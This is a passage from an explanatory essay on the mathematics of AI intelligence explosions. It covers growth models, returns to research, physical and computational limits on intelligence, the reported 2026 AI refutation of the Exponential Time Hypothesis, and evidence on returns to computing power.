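Here L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive they are. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and represents duplication, since researchers working at the same time get in each other's way or discover the same things. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make only about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the percentage growth a fixed team can achieve falls by about 29 per cent each time A doubles.

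A fixed number of researchers therefore can't keep up exponential growth. To see how fast the number must rise, divide both sides by A. The percentage growth rate is then δ × L^λ ÷ A^β, which stays constant only if L^λ and A^β rise in step. When L doubles once, L^λ doubles λ times, so A has to double λ/β times to match it. This ratio is r, the returns to research. (When the workforce grows at a steady rate, the total research done so far doubles as often as the workforce does, so r is also the number of doublings of A per doubling of cumulative effort.)

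Now let AI systems do the research. If A is the efficiency of AI software and C is the available compute, the number of AI researchers is C × A. Putting this in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

With compute fixed, this is the standard model with p = 1 + λ − β. More efficient software allows more AI researchers to run, which adds λ to the exponent, while new ideas become harder to find, which subtracts β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β, that is, if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio also corresponds to k in the chain reaction, because one doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which eventually produces r further doublings.

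If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2, p is 1.1, and each doubling takes about 93 per cent as long as the one before. If ideas get harder to find somewhat faster, so that β is 0.75, then r is 0.8, p is 0.85, and each doubling takes about 11 per cent longer than the one before. The table gives the total time in years if the first doubling takes one year.

| Increase in efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
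|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| About a thousandfold | 7.5 | 10 | 16.7 |
| About a millionfold | 11.2 | 20 | 63.9 |
| About a billionfold | 13.1 | 30 | 197 |
| Infinite | 14.9 | never | never |

A thousandfold increase takes a little over twice as long at 0.8 as at 1.2, and a billionfold increase takes fifteen times as long. Crossing the threshold therefore affects how far the process eventually goes much more than what happens in the first few years.

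How sharply progress accelerates depends on β as well as r, because p equals 1 + β × (r − 1). If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 97 per cent as long as the one before, instead of 93 per cent.

The results also depend heavily on the assumption of fixed compute. Suppose instead that compute doubles every two years and r is 0.8. If the research workforce grew only in proportion to compute, software efficiency would double every two and a half years. When efficiency gains also increase the number of AI researchers, the rate settles at a doubling every six months. The feedback multiplies the growth rate by five, which is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8), the same sum as in the chain reaction. So an r below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration from software alone, but the loop can still make progress several times faster for as long as compute keeps growing.

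The value of r is an empirical question, and research tasks that only humans can do would weaken the loop. But Ord regards the model as something like a lower bound, because it counts only efficiency, and AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the standard model, growth is either exponential or slower, or it reaches infinity on some date. Ord shows that the model has no cases in between because of the formula it uses. The time needed to reach infinity is the sum of the times for all the small steps on the way, and this sum is finite only if improvement speeds up quickly enough as A rises. Otherwise A never reaches infinity, though it can still grow faster than any exponential.

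His main example is a speed of improvement proportional to A × log(A). The logarithm of A then grows exponentially, so the number of zeros in A doubles at regular intervals. A goes from 100 to 10,000, 100 million and 10 million billion, but never reaches infinity. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had already preferred the same formula because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

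If improvement is continuous, this is a narrow band of possibilities, and a slight increase in duplication or difficulty would push growth back out of it. In practice, improvement comes in rounds, because a company trains a model, uses it in research, and trains another some months later. Suppose A starts at 1 and each round adds the square of A. The values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. Under the continuous version of the same rule, with p equal to 2, A reaches infinity by the time the first round ends. In rounds of fixed length, A stays finite at every date, because only a finite number of rounds come before it and each adds a finite amount.

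A singularity becomes possible again if the rounds get shorter. Ord proves that, for growth in rounds, there is a mathematical singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in A add up to infinity.

Both conditions must hold. Chalmers's combined intelligence and speed explosion meets both if every generation gains 10 per cent. In his example where the gains halve with each generation, it meets only the first, so intelligence levels off.

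The theorem implies that growth can be extremely fast without producing a singularity. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite, so there is no singularity however large the gains are. In one of Ord's examples, every round multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. Starting from 1, A would have 620 digits after four rounds, which take just over two years.

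In his contrasting example, round n takes slightly less time (1/n^1.01 years) and adds only 1/n to A. This system reaches a singularity after about 100 years. Halfway there, A has risen by about 69. The system without a singularity is plainly more explosive over any period that would matter to people, so ruling out a singularity doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion.

### A floor on generation time

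It seems possible to rule out the singularity, though. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, even a millisecond, infinitely many generations can't fit into a finite time. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could shrink to zero. The loops that contribute to better AI differ enormously in length. Replacing the current method of printing chips takes decades, developing a better way to train a model takes months, and an AI can rewrite its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds. But the short loops affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research. A model that kept redesigning its scaffold but not itself would probably run out of improvements quickly.

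Generation time, the length of one round of improvement, differs from doubling time, which also falls when the gain per round increases. If every round takes a year and the gains keep growing, the doubling time shrinks towards zero without a singularity. Similarly, a monthly growth rate that rose by ten percentage points each month could go on rising forever without A becoming infinite, although under the standard model growth of 10 per cent, then 20, then 30 would look like the approach to a singularity.

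Ord considers it quite plausible that each round would improve A by a constant percentage until a ceiling comes near. In that case an intelligence explosion would go through several phases:

1. Human researchers produce exponential progress at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor, and progress is exponential again at a much higher rate.
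4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

If each round improves A by 10 per cent, for example, and the generation time falls from a year to a month, growth rises from 10 per cent a year to 214 per cent. A would then more than triple every year, an extraordinary change, but without a singularity.

The doubtful assumption is that each round brings a constant percentage gain. This is Chalmers's proportionality thesis in another form, and if ideas get harder to find, gains per round may shrink even as the rounds get shorter. If each round instead adds a fixed amount, growth is only linear once rounds reach their minimum length. Ord points out that a high but steady pace could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, companies would make a decade of progress every year.

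### Loops that run out

Power laws can describe progress that slows down forever but not progress that stops. To get a ceiling, modelers have to add one. The usual way is logistic growth, which multiplies the exponential formula by the fraction of room that remains:

dA/dt = c × A × (1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling on A. When A is at 1 per cent of K, growth is 99 per cent as fast as it would be with no ceiling. At half of K it is half as fast, and near K it is close to zero. Faster-than-exponential growth can level off in the same way. The ceiling might come from physics, the type of chip or algorithm in use, or a lack of training data. It might also come from the growing complexity of the system, in which case progress could stop well short of the best possible design.

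Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a loop that speeds itself up for a while and then stops doing so. His measure of capability, x, is the logarithm of how much more cheaply AI can do a fixed set of research tasks. The central quantity is a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

Reproduction number = χ × a ÷ σ

The feedback strength a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later AI research. The factor χ (chi) is the fraction of this effect that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system. Dividing by σ (sigma), the rate at which research gets harder, gives the number. Above 1, a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 it fades. If nothing is lost on the way, a equals λ and σ equals β, the formula reduces to r. Tom Cunningham and eight other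 economists independently found a closely related threshold in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which, as METR (2026) explains, works through a series of simple models of how AI may accelerate AI research. (METR is an organization that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI systems.)

In Jones's equation, β is a constant. Burtsev instead makes research harder as x approaches a frontier at x = 1, where σ goes to infinity. If the feedback stays finite, the reproduction number must therefore fall below 1 before x reaches the frontier. He also assumes that χ rises from a half today towards 1 as AI becomes more capable. He places human-level general AI at x = 0.5 and superintelligence at x = 0.8, and chooses the basic speed of research so that general AI arrives after 24 years without any feedback. The table gives his results for different feedback strengths and the range of x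 in which his formula gives a reproduction number above 1.

| Feedback strength a | Reproduction number above 1 | Years to general AI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| 0.5 | never | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| 3 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| 6 | 0 to 0.67 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| 15 | 0 to 0.87 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

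With a feedback strength of 3, the reproduction number starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 and falls below 1 again well before AI reaches the human level. Even this brief period above 1 brings superintelligence forward by more than 70 years. With a strength of 0.5, the loop never amplifies itself, but superintelligence still arrives 22 years sooner than it would without feedback. With a strength of 15, AI reaches the human level and superintelligence less than half a year apart, within a single period above 1.

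The years in this table aren't forecasts, because no one has measured a, χ or σ, and Burtsev picked values that would produce clearly different outcomes. The frontier is also an assumption, so every loop dying out in the model isn't evidence that real ones would. He treats the frontier as belonging to one research approach, such as a particular kind of neural network, so a new approach could move it outward and start another episode. But the pattern across the table doesn't depend much on the exact dates. Stronger feedback shortens the later stages far more than the earlier ones, because its effects compound.

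In his model, a small advantage can grow in each cycle by at most a factor equal to the reproduction number, because each gain must be built into a new system before it can contribute to further gains. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a half-year cycle, the limit is a factor of 2.25 a year. More money or researchers can bring growth closer to this limit, but only shorter cycles or a higher reproduction number can raise it.

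The loop can also be larger than one company. Suppose that two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work, and that each gets another 0.5 from the other's discoveries. A gain that both share then produces a further gain 1.1 times as large, so together they exceed the threshold of 1, although neither does alone. This fits Hanson's view that progress comes from the whole economy better than Yudkowsky's view that a single system could outpace the rest. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three groups that share their advances freely get from general AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, with 20 per cent less research effort than three secretive laboratories, which take 6.1 years.

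A shortage of hardware can slow the process without affecting the feedback. In another scenario, superintelligence needs 100 times as much effective compute as general AI, and the available supply grows by about 28 per cent a year. Growing the supply 100-fold at that rate would take 18 years. If the world already has eight times the compute general AI needs when general AI arrives, Burtsev finds no delay, because capability rises slowly enough for construction to keep up. If it has only twice as much, the shortage lengthens the step to superintelligence but does not change where the process ends.

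### What the models measure

All of these results depend on what A stands for, because Chalmers's problem of choosing a scale for intelligence also affects growth rates. If A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and if A grows as fast as the A × log(A) formula implies, its logarithm grows exponentially. It is equally correct to say that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings or exponentially in their odds of winning, because the rating is a logarithm of those odds.

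Ord shows that whether there is a singularity doesn't depend on which measure a researcher picks, as long as the measures always grow without limit together. For example, if A goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm does too, on the same date. Whether growth is faster than exponential often does depend on the measure.

This answers only part of Chalmers's worry. A singularity appears on all these measures, but a minimum generation time would prevent it, so the real process probably won't have one. Dates are safer to use than growth rates, because the date on which an AI system can first do a particular job doesn't depend on the scale used to measure its ability.

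Some measures can go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. Engineers describe reliability by the average time between failures. A system that fails once in 100 tasks has a success rate of 99 per cent, and one that fails once in 1,000 has a success rate of 99.9 per cent. If the success rate reaches 100 per cent, the time between failures becomes infinite, but the system has only stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where the first mathematical description had an infinity that physicists later traced to the choice of coordinates.

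He thinks the time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress, has a similar weakness. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a system can complete with a given probability. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still learn from experience less well than a person, or lack creativity. Efficiency, the A in the economic models, has the same problem in a milder form. Unlimited efficiency would solve many problems, but much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and it isn't clear that more computing would help as much on other tasks. An efficiency explosion could therefore end with AI systems still worse than people at some kinds of work.

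### What a few years of data can show

The examples with r equal to 1.2 and 0.8 take 2.8 and 3.3 years to complete their first three doublings. To tell them apart, researchers would need to measure efficiency to within a few per cent, and real measurements of AI progress are much noisier. Confusion is most likely near the threshold, where a small error in r also changes the long-run outcome most.

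Better measurements wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a singularity depends on the whole future course of the process. Low returns can precede high ones, or follow them. Ord says that returns above the threshold over some range should count as evidence for an explosion, and returns below it as evidence against one, but that neither is conclusive without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. A ceiling is equally hard to detect in advance, since logistic growth at 1 per cent of its limit is almost the same as exponential growth.

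Fast progress isn't a reliable sign of a self-amplifying loop either. In Burtsev's basic model, more researchers and more money speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. A loop that has just crossed the threshold may also look like ordinary acceleration at first. He therefore proposes measuring whether each gain in AI's research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next one. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. These are probably easier to collect than Burtsev's measure. A company knows when it started and finished training a model, but to work out how much that model contributed to its successor, it has to estimate how the research would have gone without the model.

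## Physical and mathematical limits on intelligence

Models in which self-improvement levels off, such as the logistic one, assume a ceiling without showing where it is. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord lists six things that could provide one:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and it could still lose an unfair game.
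- **Intelligence per unit of resource.** With the best possible hardware and algorithms, a given amount of matter and energy supports only so much intelligence. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars.
- **The hardware paradigm.** The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer.
- **The algorithmic paradigm.** Likewise, the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best program for the same computer.
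- **Training data.** Existing data contain little about skills that people can't put into words, or about the context in which people act.
- **The starting system.** Flaws in the first self-improving AI could stall the process before it reaches any of the other ceilings.

People who discuss an intelligence explosion often assume that it would continue until it reached the first of these. Ord points out that it could stop well before that, and that two explosions with different starting points might end at different levels.

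### Energy and matter

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found that erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains that the laws of physics never merge two different states of the world into one, so information erased from a computer's memory must go into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. A logical AND loses information, because an output of 0 doesn't reveal which inputs produced it. A NOT loses none, so there is no minimum amount of heat it must release.

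At room temperature, one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses this figure to estimate a limit on arithmetic. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases eight bits, which the paper rounds up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips manage about 10^13, so their energy efficiency could improve roughly three-millionfold.

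Hutter cites estimates that the brain performs 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second, and it runs on about 20 watts. If those estimates are right, the brain is five to fifty times as efficient as a current chip but still at least 60,000 times less efficient than Landauer's principle allows. That limit applies only to computers that erase information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible steps can carry out any computation, so a machine that erased almost nothing could in principle be more efficient than the limit allows.

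A second limit is on speed. A quantum system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E seconds to reach a distinguishable new state (ħ is the reduced Planck constant), so it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. For one kilogram of matter, Lloyd sets E equal to mc² and gets 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Hans-Joachim Bremermann had earlier calculated a quarter of that, c²/h per kilogram, though Lloyd notes that critics accused him of misreading the uncertainty principle. Dividing the energy among more logic gates doesn't raise the total, because each gate then runs more slowly. A kilogram could therefore run a few very fast minds or many slow ones with the same total computation.

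Lloyd's limit is more than 30 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the brain, even if each brain operation counts as a thousand of his elementary ones. Reaching it would require using all the energy in the matter for computation, and Lloyd warns that engineers may never manage this. But the much tighter Landauer limit also leaves a lot of room for improvement over the brain.

Using more matter also increases computing power, but it can't sustain exponential growth forever. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space a civilization can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and exponential growth in computing would eventually require more matter than that volume contains.

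### From computing power to intelligence

None of this shows that intelligence could increase by the same factors. Suppose the only way to solve a puzzle is to try every combination of a row of switches. Each additional switch doubles the work. With the same energy as today's chips, a computer at the Landauer limit could solve a puzzle with about 21 more switches. Going from a brain's computing power to that of Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would add about 115 switches.

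Extra computing power helps more than this on most tasks, but many algorithms eventually stop benefiting from it. Hutter notes that some search and planning algorithms find the best possible answer if they have enough computing power, but that algorithms for realistic learning problems often level off below the best answer, however much computing power they have.

Davidson and his coauthors therefore estimate how much effective compute could still increase, which counts a better algorithm as if it were additional hardware. An algorithm that gets the same result with a tenth of the computing raises effective compute tenfold.

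| Source of improvement | Room left, in factors of ten |
|---|---|
| Software | about 13 |
| Chip design, current type of chip | about 2 |
| Chip design, up to the Landauer limit | about 6 |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| More chips, with all the sun's energy | about 14 |

Software alone could thus raise effective compute by about 13 factors of ten, or ten-trillionfold. Better chips would bring the total to 19 factors of ten, and more chips would bring it to 24 on Earth or 33 with the sun's entire energy output.

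The energy estimates are simple arithmetic. AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, so their share could grow about a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could supply around 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. The software estimate is much less certain. It assumes that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations and that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10^29. If the operations are equally useful, the brain is 100,000 times more efficient, which accounts for five of the 13 factors of ten. The other eight are the midpoint of a guess that software could improve on the brain by four to 12 factors of ten, because the brain learns from poor material, spends little time on focused study, and is the product of blind evolution.

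Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* bases a similar estimate on interviews about how far efficiency could rise beyond the brain's. In a reply to a critic, its author called such limits "especially speculative" and agreed that the range of uncertainty should be much wider. The brain is still useful evidence, because it is a working example of a more efficient learner if the count of its operations is about right, but any estimate of gains beyond the brain's efficiency is guesswork.

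Even a correct estimate of effective compute would not measure intelligence. Thirteen orders of magnitude is about 43 doublings. If each doubling makes a system slightly better at research, those 43 small improvements might or might not add up to superintelligence.

### Running out of data

A lack of data could hold back a system with plenty of computing power. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to Bostrom, argues that better algorithms alone can't produce an intelligence explosion, because intelligence growth is also limited by data and hardware, which would become more expensive to acquire as intelligence rises. But rising costs slow progress without stopping it. Better algorithms can also get more out of the same data, as children do when they learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs.

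Some data don't exist. A doctor who gives a patient one drug never sees how that patient would have done on another, and more thought can't recover the missing observation. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) examines missing data of this kind as a problem for superintelligent prediction. An AI system could run a trial on many patients, but a trial for a slowly progressing disease takes years however intelligent the system is.

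### The most intelligent agent possible

The ceiling on intelligence itself has a mathematical version. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define the intelligence of an agent π (pi) as

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or a job, as long as a computer could simulate it. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A simple program scores higher by keeping a table of which actions have led to rewards, which lets it do slightly better than chance in almost every environment.

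AIXI, the agent with the highest score, considers every environment that fits its experience so far and gives more weight to simpler ones, where simplicity is measured by K, the length of the shortest program that produces the environment. It then works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because finding K requires proving that no shorter program would work, and no general method can determine what every shorter program will eventually produce. Even if K were known, working through all possible futures would take far too much computation.

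AIXI would also make mistakes. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to a series of ten-dollar bills and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the bill for saying yes and loses it for saying no. After 12 rounds, an intelligent player says yes again, and the questioner shoots him. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and survived. No amount of intelligence would have helped a player who had only those 12 rounds to go on.

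No one knows where people fall on this scale. Legg and Hutter suggest that the human brain is so specialized for human senses that it might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. The scale is also a poor guide to how much improvement beyond the human level would matter in practice. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe can add at most about 10^−301 to the score, so an agent could learn to do a complicated, valuable job perfectly while its score hardly changed. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K, and choosing a different language can reverse the ranking of two agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify favoring simple environments.

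Given its assumptions, the formula shows that intelligence has a maximum, but not that this maximum is near the human level. It also leaves out the resources that computing requires, so a real machine would run into limits on those resources long before it came close to AIXI.

### What "no free lunch" rules out

Chollet used the "no free lunch" theorems in his argument against general intelligence. David Wolpert and William Macready proved these theorems in the 1990s under the assumption that all possible problems are equally likely. For example, if a sequence of ones and zeros begins 1, 1, 1, the next digit can be a 1, which follows the pattern, or a 0, which breaks it. If both are equally likely, predicting a 1 is right exactly as often as predicting a 0.

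Yudkowsky replied that the real world has patterns, and the mathematics behind Legg and Hutter's formula shows how much this matters. There are far fewer short programs than long sequences, so fewer than one sequence in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. An average over all sequences is therefore almost entirely an average over noise. Weighting by simplicity, as Υ does, breaks the theorems' assumption of equal likelihood, and some agents then do much better than others.

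The theorems also can't apply to the real world, because people would then be no better at solving problems than mice or random guessing. They do imply that every learner needs some assumptions about the problems it is likely to face, and that a method tuned to one kind of problem must do worse on others. A system that gets better at AI research might therefore not get better at diplomacy. That would be what Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle, and it wouldn't stop the system from improving itself.

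### Hard problems

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists computational complexity among the computer scientist Toby Walsh's reasons for doubting that an intelligence explosion is inevitable. The argument starts from NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, and P, the class for which it can also quickly find one. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

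The standard example of a hard problem in NP is 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether any setting of a group of yes-or-no variables meets every condition on a list, where each condition requires at least one of three variables to have a stated value. A quick method for 3-SAT would give quick methods for everything in NP, including many problems in scheduling, circuit layout and the search for proofs.

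If the time needed for 3-SAT doubles with every few extra variables, exponential growth in computing power brings only linear growth in the size of the problems a machine can solve. An AI that became a million times faster would handle only slightly larger problems, and better design couldn't avoid this limit, because it would apply to every possible program. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, likewise argues that theoretical limits on computation will constrain self-improving software whatever hardware it runs on.

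The first of three good replies is that an approximate answer is often enough. A delivery company doesn't need the shortest possible route if it can find one that is 1 per cent longer. But for some problems, even a good approximation is as hard to find as an exact answer. This follows from the unique games conjecture, which OpenAI's AI has proved, as *Open No More* (2026) reported on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. One example is placing guards at the junctions of a road network so that every road has a guard on at least one end. A simple method never uses more than twice as many guards as necessary, but guaranteeing a noticeably better ratio on every network is now provably as hard as 3-SAT.

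But that guarantee covers every network, including the most awkward ones, and the typical case may be much easier. Programs for 3-SAT and related problems routinely handle very large industrial examples. Finding a mathematical proof of limited length is also an NP problem, and in 2022 Fortnow thought AI was a long way from even filling in the details of his own proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he says he did not foresee AI finding the proofs themselves within five years. He is running out of real-world problems, apart from codebreaking, that would still need P to equal NP. AI still fails at most hard mathematics, and OpenAI's model solved fewer than a tenth of the open problems it was given in October.

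A designer can also choose an easier problem. An engineer who can't verify that a complicated bridge is safe can build a simpler one. Someone trying to improve AI only needs to find a better design, not the best one. Cryptography is the main exception, because an opponent sets the problem, which makes it harder to choose an easier one. Human researchers face the same complexity limits, so these limits are no reason to expect a ceiling just above the human level.

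### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The argument from hard problems needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which would rule out only polynomial-time algorithms and leave open a wide range of running times between polynomial and exponential. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced such an assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in 1999. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(c × n) time, where n is the number of variables.

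The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated refutation with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic then released its own. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time, whose exponent grows in proportion to n × log log n ÷ √(log n) instead of n. For large enough problems, this exponent is less than any fixed fraction of n. A stronger version of the hypothesis is therefore also false, and the many proofs of difficulty that assumed either version no longer hold.

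The effects vary by problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the guard problem gets a faster algorithm automatically, but that several problems that require a connected solution apparently don't. For the problem of grouping similar items with the fewest corrections to the data, *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) needed a new translation into 3-SAT to get the speedup.

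The refutation makes no practical difference. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) lowers the threshold for algorithms of this type, but shows that none of them has any advantage on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2^266).

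A slightly weaker conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, could also replace the Exponential Time Hypothesis for most purposes. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that this conjecture is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict it. If it is true, exponential growth in computing power still brings only slightly more than linear growth in the size of the problems that can be solved, at least for the hardest cases.

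The refutation does weaken the grounds for believing in such limits. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives as its first reason for believing that P ≠ NP that many people have tried and failed to find fast algorithms, though it concedes that this is not mathematical evidence. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had that kind of support for 27 years. Human failures are an especially poor guide in the case of an intelligence explosion, where the question is what a better researcher could find.

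AI has also proved that some limits are real. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that both companies proved an algebraic version of P ≠ NP in November. It also describes a limit on matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in training a neural network. The schoolbook method takes about n^3 steps for matrices with n rows and columns. In October OpenAI lowered the exponent to 2.25, and in November it proved that no method built from ordinary arithmetic steps can do better. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the lower exponent alone would cut the number of steps by a factor of 1,000, but the fast methods have so much fixed overhead that nobody uses them at that size. The proof limits one part of AI software, and current practice is still far from that limit.

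P versus NP remains open. In early October, Fortnow wrote that none of OpenAI's new results brought a solution closer, and in November he still expected a solution to need techniques that AI wouldn't come up with on its own.

### How far ahead anyone can see

Prediction has a stricter limit. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, a forecast with an initial error e reaches the largest tolerable error E after

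d × log2(E ÷ e) days

If forecast errors double every d days, measuring ten times as precisely extends the forecast by d × log2(10), or about 3.3 × d days, however precise the measurements already were. For example, if errors double every two days and start at 1 per cent of the tolerable size, the forecast is useful for 13.3 days. Tenfold better measurements extend that to 19.9 days, and measurements a million times better extend it only to 53.2. The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than this. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in the smallest eddies grow fastest, so each improvement in precision extends the forecast by less than the one before.

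These calculations assume a perfect model of the system, so greater intelligence can extend the forecast only by finding better ways to measure. People can be just as hard to predict when they want to be. Against an opponent who plays rock, paper, scissors at random, a superintelligence would win a third of the rounds on average, the same as any other player.

Controlling a system takes much less foresight than predicting it. A pilot can keep a plane level through turbulence that nobody could have forecast, by correcting for each gust. Similarly, an AI that reacted faster than people do could steer events it couldn't foresee, so being unable to forecast far ahead would limit its long-range plans much more than its power in general.

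### Which ceilings are close

Intelligence at the human level, or not far above it, already runs into limits on what it can forecast, how well it can do against opponents who act randomly, and what it can infer when observations are missing. A far more intelligent system would still face these limits. Improving AI rarely depends on overcoming them, because researchers can build and test a design instead of predicting exactly how it will perform. But they have to wait for the results, so these limits are more likely to set a minimum time for each round of improvement than to stop the process.

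The limits on energy and matter are far above the level of the brain, and so are the limits on software if Davidson and his coauthors are even roughly right. These limits would determine where an intelligence explosion ended but wouldn't prevent one. The closest limit with a numerical estimate is the 200-fold improvement that Davidson and his coauthors expect from the current type of chip, which is less than eight doublings. Self-improvement that depended on better chips of this type would reach that limit fairly soon.

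Nobody has a good estimate for two of Ord's ceilings, the one set by the best possible neural network and the one set by the flaws of the first self-improving system. Either could be just above the human level. But each applies to a particular approach, so it would hold only until people or machines found a better approach.

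## Returns to more intelligence in games, brains and science

Even if the limits on intelligence are high, each step towards them might bring very little benefit. Nobody can test this directly by making a mind 10 per cent more intelligent and measuring what else improves. The closest evidence available comes from game programs, whose computing power engineers can increase at will, from comparisons between brains, and from the results that AI produced in mathematics during 2026.

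### What ten times the computing power buys

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) draws on decades of records from five fields to compare performance with the computing power used to achieve it.

| Task | Effect of ten times the computing power | Variation that computing power explains | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 more rating points | 88 per cent | 31 |
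| Go | 246 more rating points | 49 per cent | 104 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94 per cent | 22 |
| Predicting the shapes of proteins | 6.7 more points out of 100 | 87 per cent | 5 |
| Offshore oil drilling by BP | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85 per cent | 33 |

In each field, every tenfold increase in computing power adds about the same amount to performance, so steady progress requires computing power to grow exponentially. In chess, this is mainly because the number of positions multiplies with each move a program looks ahead. If players have ten possible moves each turn, a program that looks four moves ahead has 10,000 positions to consider, and one that looks six moves ahead has a million.

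The oil figures also show a problem getting harder over time. With constant computing power, BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year as the easy wells ran out, so the company needed ten times the computing power about every three years to keep its success rate steady. The oil data are the weakest of the larger data sets, because Thompson and colleagues had to leave out three other oil companies whose data were too sparse or unreliable.

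Linear returns were still enough to take chess programs through the whole human range. Between 1957 and 2019, their computing power grew about 100-millionfold, and they went from novices to far better than any person. By 2021 the program Stockfish was rated 3547, while the highest rating any human has achieved is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, the 665-point gap corresponds to about 560 times as much computing power.

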